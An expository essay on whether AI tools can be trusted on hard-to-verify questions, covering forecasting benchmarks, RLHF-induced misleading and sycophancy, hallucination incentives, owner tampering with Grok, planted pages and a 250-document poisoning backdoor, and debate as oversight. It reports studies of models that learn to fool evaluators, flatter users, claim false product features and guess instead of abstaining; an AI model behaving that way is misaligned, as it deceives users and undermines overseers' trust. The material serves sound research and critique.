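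A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem was worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an authority on the proof checker Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports.

### Engineering and research judgement

The gap between doing a task correctly and judging what is worth doing is easier to see when one system attempts both. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, one question per agent, and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from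 tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or in their training data.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of credit for the model and separate funds for computing. Both did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Eleven collaborators had answered a question beforehand about how the agents would do, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

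The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each used less than half of its credit. The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't rethink the design.

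Code gives an error message when it fails, but a researcher gets no such signal that an idea deserves another week of work. The result fits the view that AI is much better where feedback is quick. The evidence is weak, though, because the test involved only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

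Even human reviewers are an inconsistent standard here. NeurIPS, the large AI conference that received both original papers, has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. The AI reviewers could not settle the matter either. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so it might reject everything, like the tool that calls every drug combination safe. Testing this would require giving it good papers as well.

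### Forecasting, where the truth arrives

Forecasting requires much of the same loose judgement as policy or strategy, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. It is therefore the best test of how well AI handles questions that no textbook answers.

Most researchers grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% each time and is right eight times in ten scores

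0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. Overstating one's confidence worsens the score. If the first forecaster had claimed 95% and still been right eight times in ten, their score would have risen to about 0.18.

The score also measures how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, which calibration does not. The calibrated forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning scores 0.21. A colleague who is also perfectly calibrated, but says 70% on a third of the days and 10% on the others, gets a better score of 0.13.

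The usual human benchmark for AI forecasting is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models seemed to beat the site's ordinary crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters also clearly beat a team of the best bots.

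The gap has since narrowed on ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the test combines market questions, taken from prediction markets where people bet on events, with dataset questions, taken from databases of things such as share prices and armed conflicts. The leaderboard converts Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

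Early in 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the human mark on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI. The p-value for Cassi AI's entry was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 41% of the time. A test with too few questions could give the same p-value even if one side were better, so this result doesn't demonstrate that they are equal.

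The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* notes that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and on a different set, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A reader of its earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future*, objected that the comparison disadvantages the AI because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats its members.

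On market questions, entrants receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters on the board in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, nearly all (442) did worse than if they had copied the price, and none did better once he corrected for running so many tests. The board's market scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could forecast an event nobody is betting on, which is when people would most want a model's forecast.

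Some of the commentary comes from companies with something to sell. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, stressed in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that humans had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, stressed how close the models had come overall. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats one founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. The blog's author believes the claim, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to say so, so such stories can't show what a typical system would earn.

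### Answers that leak into the test

ForecastBench uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. Many other tests use past events because the results are available immediately, but the model may have already seen the answer. Daniel Paleka and colleagues made this a central warning in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The model may have read about the event in training, or, if it can search the web, it may find a page with an old date that contains a later update. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a tester in 2026 uses only questions that have already been settled, and one of them is whether a certain volcano will erupt before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2040.

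*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that appeared to beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). The system's raw score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, and it moved ahead only after the researchers used a formula to rescale its probabilities but not the crowd's. A critic found that the result did not hold on other questions, and the review considers leaked answers a plausible cause. Using models trained only on old text would make such tests much less vulnerable to leaks.

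### How many answers a record needs

A tool that is right 85% of the time is noticeably better than one that is right 80% of the time, but it takes a lot of questions to tell them apart. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For a single tool tested against a fixed mark of 80%, the number of questions is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 470

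The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Comparing two tools, each on its own set of questions, takes about 900 questions per tool.

Collecting 470 outcomes is easy when forecasts look only a few weeks ahead. But if an institute began in 2026 to ask an AI tool twenty questions a year about events thirty years ahead, it would not have the 470th outcome until 2079. If it asked all 470 questions in 2026, it would have the outcomes in 2056, but by then nobody would be using the tool.

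Errors would also cluster, since one war or pandemic could upset dozens of forecasts together. If correctness on any two questions had a correlation of just 0.05, the 470 answers would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Grading the stated probabilities, and not just whether each answer was right, gives more information per answer but doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes.

Trust in a thirty-year forecast therefore has to rest on the forecaster's record with short-range ones. That record can mislead, because forecasters can do well over three months by assuming that most things will stay as they are. Over thirty years that assumption often fails, and a tool's short-range record would not reveal that it had learned little else.

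### The argument from a track record

People who trust an AI tool on a question that nobody can check often rely on its successes elsewhere. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. The tool has been accurate on the questions that people could check.
2. The process that made it accurate there works as well on the questions that nobody can check.
3. Nothing pushes the unchecked answers away from the truth.

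So the tool is reliable on the unchecked questions too.

This reasoning is ordinary. The woman's pharmacist has been right about common drugs, so she believes him about a rare one. She has grounds for all three premises, because his training covered both kinds of drug and he could lose his licence for a careless answer about either. With an AI tool, honest testing can establish the first premise, but the other two are much harder to support.

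The second premise is doubtful because of how developers now train models to reason. A model attempts many problems in mathematics and programming, a program scores its answers for correctness, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. On questions that can't be scored this way, the model's accuracy depends on whether it has learned general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for its own mistakes, or only habits that suit problems with a known answer.

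In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a formal checker, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for the Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the researchers, describes the method as general training on "hard-to-verify tasks". A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, denied that proofs are hard to verify and asked for results from a field where answers are. The objection is fair, because mathematicians agree on what a proof is, which allowed three former medallists to grade these. The result shows that training can work where checking an answer takes a lot of work, but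 not whether it can work where there is no standard to check against.

Broader tests give mixed results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Maggie Huan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than twenty openly available models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry those gains over to other kinds of task. The training method mattered a great deal. In a controlled comparison using only mathematics problems, models that learned by trial and scoring kept or improved their other abilities, while models that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some.

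OpenAI's report on its model o3, also from 2025, shows that a model can get better at checkable problems while getting worse at declining questions it can't answer correctly. o3 was far better at mathematics and programming than its predecessor o1, but on a test of facts about people it invented answers 33% of the time, against 16% for o1. It also got more answers right, because it attempted more of them. Both models are old now, and the figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

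Every study of this kind is limited to tasks that somebody can score, because researchers have to score the second task to measure whether training carries over. The shadow evaluations come closest to a real test, since the graders used expert judgement and had no answer key. In them, excellent engineering came with poor research judgement, which is evidence against the second premise. Forecasting is more encouraging, because general models have come close to the best humans at a task full of messy evidence. However, developers can tune forecasting systems on thousands of settled questions, which they could not do for the future of digital minds.

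The third premise can fail even if the second holds. A developer has a strong reason to correct a chatbot's mistakes about ibuprofen, because pharmacists will notice them. It has less reason to correct slanted answers about whether AI companies need stricter regulation, and may even profit from them. Training that rewards answers people like can also push a chatbot towards saying whatever persuades them.

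A failure of judgement and a slant also look different to the user. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. The papers were weak, and experts could see that. A capable tool with a slant, however, might write an excellent essay on regulation and give the reader no reason to suspect it.

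Testers can support the third premise if the tool can't distinguish the answers they will check from the rest, because a slant then can't depend on whether an answer will be checked. They could mix in questions with sealed answers, or audit a random sample afterwards, as mathematicians could with OpenAI's manuscripts. This doesn't work in philosophy, because nobody has sealed answers to mix in. A model's record in mathematics gives some reason to think that it will reason validly about crabs, but no reason to think that it has the right view of which behaviour shows that an animal can feel.

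## How a tool can move away from the truth without anyone noticing

A chatbot could give the woman a well-argued answer about crabs that is wrong for reasons unrelated to crabs. The people who rated its answers during training may have liked animals, or she may have hinted at the answer she hoped for. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call this fault epistemic misalignment. Forethought describes an epistemically misaligned tool as one that steers people's thinking by something other than the truth, without their noticing.

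A chatbot making an ordinary error may give too high a dose one day and too low a dose the next, and a pharmacist can catch the mistake. Misalignment pushes answers in a consistent direction, such as towards what the user already believes or what the tool's owner wants them to believe, so asking again doesn't help.

It also differs from lying, which means asserting what one believes to be false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure this difference in *Machine Bullshit*. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. They estimate a model's belief from the probability it gives a statement in a multiple-choice question, then correlate that with its answers to users. A correlation near 1 indicates sincerity, one near −1 systematic lying, and one near 0 indifference. A misaligned tool can still score as sincere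 if training has slanted its beliefs, because its answers will match them.

A tool with no goals of its own can still mislead people if its developers trained it on the wrong signal. It can mislead them as badly as a system trying to disempower them, which would have a reason to do so wherever they couldn't check its answers. Forethought treats power-seeking AI as a separate danger, which may or may not be present as well.

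### What happens when a judge picks the winner

That wrong signal is usually a stand-in for truth, such as a rating. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. School exam results are a fair guide to learning until teachers' pay depends on them and teachers start teaching to the test.

The effect can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers to a question and keeps the best. Each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and its persuasiveness, which the judge can't tell apart. Quality and persuasiveness are independent and normally distributed around zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and persuasiveness has a standard deviation of s. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning answer has, on average,

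quality = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

persuasiveness = 2.51 × s² / √(1 + s²)

A judge who saw only quality (s = 0) would pick an answer with 2.5 units of it. When s is 1, the winning answer has 1.8 units each of quality and persuasiveness. When s is 2, it has only 1.1 units of quality and 4.5 of persuasiveness. The judge would not notice that anything had gone wrong, because the winning score rises from 3.5 to 5.6 as s goes from 1 to 2. Choosing from more answers doesn't help much. When s is 2, the winner among 10,000 answers still has slightly less quality than the winner among 100 when s is 1.

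In this example the winner is still better than an average answer, so selection has wasted effort without doing harm. Selection does harm if persuasive answers tend to be worse. With s at 2 and a correlation of −0.6 between persuasiveness and quality, the winner's quality is 0.3 units below average, so the judge would have done better by picking at random.

For questions with an answer key, s is close to zero. It grows as checking gets harder, because the judge has to rely more on how good an answer sounds. Forethought therefore worries most about conceptual research and least about forecasting. A shortage of ground truth may just keep tools weak. The danger comes when a training method is good enough to produce a powerful tool but is aimed at something slightly different from the truth.

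### Training on approval

Developers make a similar selection when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers at a time and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people prefer answers that sound right, the chatbot can improve its score by sounding right.

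In the classic experiment on this, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and did not tell the judges which version of the model had produced an answer.

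Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering experiments, correctness seems to have fallen slightly, by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of these wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering experiment and from 30% to 48% in programming. In the same question-answering experiment, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

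The trained question-answering model invented statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tend to try. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on these two models.

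For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which could be seen as building the flaw in. But they chose that reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, and it agreed with human judgements almost as well as human judges agreed with each other. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. A bigger limitation is that the models were tiny by current standards and the evaluators had little time. An expert with a week might catch errors that a student missed in ten minutes, though most people spend less than ten minutes on a chatbot's answer.

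Liang and colleagues later looked at what a model says when it knows the truth and when it knows that it doesn't. In a simulated shop, an AI assistant could see a product's features but the shopper saw only the price. When the model knew that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed the feature was there 12% of the time before it was trained for the shopper's immediate satisfaction, and 68% of the time afterward. When it had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 21% to 85%. Training had mostly weakened the link between what the model said and its own estimates of what was true, which had not worsened to a similar degree. This was another small model, trained on a crude reward that no responsible developer would use alone. But the effect was largest when the model had no information, the case closest to a hard-to-verify domain.

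### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is the best-documented form of this fault in commercial chatbots. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when training makes it worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and a share p of the untrained model's possible answers agree with her. If training gives agreeing answers w times as much weight on average as answers that correct her, the share that agree becomes

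p × w / (p × w + 1 − p)

With p at 20% and w at 3, agreement rises to 43%. It rises only if w is above 1, which depends on what the raters preferred. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, as happens when a company learns from its own users' ratings.

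To see how often rewards favor sycophancy, they took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As they generated more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. So human feedback teaches truthfulness more often than flattery, at least where people can look up the answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the stages of training, disputes that human preferences cause it.

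OpenAI made this mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

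The company's tests had not caught it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the positive results. It has since said it would add such tests and let testers' doubts block a release. The episode is evidence that the fault can pass a serious review, and that people notice an extreme case quickly. A version half as flattering might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

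People may well not notice a milder version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. That figure needs some care, because the researchers chose only posts with this verdict, so the models could err only in the writer's favor, and the forum's verdict may itself be wrong.

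The experiments on people are stronger, because the researchers assigned participants at random. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either about as flattering as commercial ones or not flattering. Those with the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the study's preprint that these participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Fortune (2026) adds that participants rated flattering and non-flattering answers as about equally objective. If so, a company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings would be rewarding flattery that users had mistaken for impartial advice.

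Newer models are still sycophantic, to very different degrees. *FIGS* (2026) scored them over several rounds of conversation. Gemini 3.8 Flash received the worst of four scores in 81 of 390 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50 and GPT-6 Astra in 12. Claude Fable 5.1 received it in 31 of 386. A prompt emphasising facts cut Gemini's figure to 1, but it also made the models worse at supporting users who deserved it. Gemini's rate of failing to support them rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.9% to 25.5%.

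These scores depend a lot on how the test is built. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change an average of 46% of their answers. It also cites work showing that sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something. Most tests use another AI model to score the answers, often without checking its scores against human judgement.

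### Rewards for guessing and for winning

A tool can also drift from the truth because of how developers score its knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that models invent facts partly because tests reward guessing. Most leading tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, its expected score is 0.2 points for guessing and zero for saying "I don't know". Developers who want to top the leaderboard therefore have a reason to train models to always guess instead of admitting ignorance.

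Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising errors to match it. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so guessing at 20% confidence has an expected score of

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

and the model does better to abstain. Guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure.

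Accuracy scores alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers, as OpenAI's own figures show. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would have ranked o4-mini higher, even though it was the less reliable source.

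Wrong guesses about birthdays mislead users about how reliable the tool is, but they don't steer users the way flattery does, because the errors scatter in all directions. If a chatbot has learned to guess rather than say "I don't know", the woman can't tell whether an answer is based on good evidence or made up. The most truthful answer to her question about crabs may be "nobody knows".

Training a model to win arguments can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Models changed more minds when they put more information in their arguments, but the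 methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The *Science* study suggests that training a model only to persuade would lead it to make more false claims, even if nobody intended that, though it doesn't establish that the false claims were what persuaded people. This is compatible with Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories, in which a model changed minds with claims that were almost all true. There are plenty of true things to say against a well-known conspiracy theory, but a model pushed to produce as many facts as possible on any political question may run out of true ones.

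Models have become much more persuasive. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Good teachers are persuasive too, so persuasiveness is not in itself a fault. But if the gap between the best and worst arguers widens faster than judges improve, s in the selection example grows and a high rating becomes weaker evidence of quality.

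### Owners, advertisers and planted pages

The pressures described so far can operate without anyone wanting a particular answer, but a tool's owners sometimes do want one. The clearest documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI acknowledged that Grok's instructions had been changed in both cases, said the changes were unauthorised, reversed them and began publishing the instructions.

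The New York Times (2025) put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July, changes to the instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. This shows that a few lines of text can shift a chatbot's politics within days, but not which version was closer to the truth. The claim that Musk personally ordered any particular change is mostly inferred from his public complaints about Grok's answers.

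Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written by Grok. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared it with Wikipedia in *What Did Elon Change?* (2025). Much of it closely followed Wikipedia's text, but it cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Its sourcing is therefore weaker, though careless automation could explain that as easily as an agenda could. Grokipedia may also influence people who don't read it, since the Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited it in some answers.

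Advertising gives owners a more ordinary motive. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It labels them, keeps them apart from the answers and says that they don't influence the answers. There is no good public evidence that they do, but a 2024 experiment suggests that people would struggle to notice if they did. Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 participants a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers. Participants had trouble detecting the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained them.

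A tool could drift this way without its company planning to deceive anyone. Forethought, in an essay on how AI could improve or damage public understanding, imagines a company that uses something like its own profits as a training signal without considering how this affects the answers. A chatbot trained like that might recommend products or praise itself without any employee having decided that it should. This is a forecast, and no company is known to have done it.

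Outsiders can influence answers too, by publishing web pages meant for AI tools to pick up. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his own website that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it. He had chosen a subject with no other page to contradict his, which made the trick much easier. Many questions about small companies, minor politicians or obscure treatments are vulnerable for the same reason.

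Claims that governments do this on a large scale are harder to assess. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda in 33% of its tests. The network publishes millions of articles but has few human readers, so NewsGuard concluded that it was aimed at AI. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to the network, mostly on topics where better sources were scarce. NewsGuard had chosen stories that the network was already spreading, which would raise its figure. It is well established that chatbots sometimes repeat such pages, but not how much the network has changed what they usually say.

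Pages can also affect a model through its training. In a 2025 study, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever they met a trigger phrase, and that this number hardly changed with model size. The study shows that planted text can affect a model's output, but not that it can implant a convincing falsehood, because triggering gibberish is much simpler than changing what a model says about a war or a drug. Marchal and colleagues describe how a falsehood might then spread. An agent reads an invented story about a company's collapse and puts it in a report, and other systems pick up that report until the story seems to have several independent sources.

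### Will better models fix this?

Some of this trouble may fade as models improve. A model that knows more has less need to guess, and a company embarrassed by its model's flattery can train it away. The formula from Shapira and colleagues also helps to explain why a flawed reward does little damage on matters a model knows firmly. If a model knows the answer so well that only 1% of its possible replies agree with a user's mistake, a reward that triples the weight on agreement raises that share to just 3%. The same reward took a less certain model from 20% to 43%.

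Some errors have become less common. GPT-6 Astra received the worst score in *FIGS* about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Invented answers to short factual questions fell by about two-thirds from the first to the second of OpenAI's two small models. The second model got slightly fewer questions right, so the improvement came from better training, which made it abstain more often, rather than from greater knowledge.

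Sycophancy has not fallen steadily either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured it across three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 2.0 score. The rise was small on average and concentrated in certain models and kinds of question. It is still evidence against the idea that sycophancy disappears as models improve, since each generation was more capable than the last. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, though these studies mostly concern older models.

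A more capable tool can also be more misleading. A model that writes better can argue more persuasively for a wrong answer, and in the *Science* study GPT-4.5 made less accurate claims than some older and smaller models. Liang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step before answering, which usually improves their mathematics, increased empty rhetoric and statements that were true but misleading. Greater capability doesn't reduce an owner's influence either, because a more capable model will follow slanted instructions more skilfully. Better models might recognise planted pages more often, but when a planted page is the only source, they may have nothing to compare it with.

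The encouraging results also come from questions where someone could count the errors. OpenAI could reduce false birthdays because it had the real ones, and it could train against flattery once users had complained about it. For hard-to-verify questions, such as those about crabs, nobody has a list of right answers to train against.

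## Ways to check an answer when there is no answer key

A teacher who has lost the answer key can still learn a lot from an exam paper by following the working line by line, looking for answers that contradict each other, or having two pupils who disagree argue it out. AI researchers have developed versions of all three methods, mostly as forms of scalable oversight, in which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise systems that know more than they do. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). The people did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they had done unaided.

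In nearly every experiment in this field, researchers use questions with known answers and hide the answers from the judge, as they do in tests of whether training carries over to other tasks. There is little practical experience, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

### Debate

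In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Each debater can attack the other's claims, and the judge picks a winner, which the developer can reward in training. The method relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and answers the judge's questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

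In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Software checked whether each passage the debaters quoted was really in the story. Human judges got 60% of the questions right on their own, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Language models acting as judges got 48%, 54% and 76%. When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments for each side, the model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Persuasiveness misled people in the experiments on training for approval, but in these debates an equally persuasive opponent seems to have prevented that.

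Most of this gain disappears when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge stronger ones on nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but when no text was hidden from the judge, debate helped it little or not at all compared with answering alone. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant often has to defend a wrong answer. When the researchers let the consultant choose which answer to defend, the judge was just as likely to believe it when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one.

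*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it. Compared with consultancy, the criticism helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, where it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the objections as testimony and checked less than it had without a critic. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits the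 earlier results, since a debater who has read the story knows more than a judge who hasn't.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people come to a question about vaccines or rent with an open mind. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancies barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The sceptics gained about as much from debate as the others did, but they also gained from consultancy, and for them the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

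Most worryingly, only 49% of judges who started with the correct answer kept it when a lone consultant argued against it. The judges' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. After consultancies, it had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. After debates, the score was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

A larger experiment found the same pattern with less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. Despite this improvement, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected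 from random guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not seen debated. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence of an effect. Another of their results counts against having similar AI judges deliberate together, because a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one.

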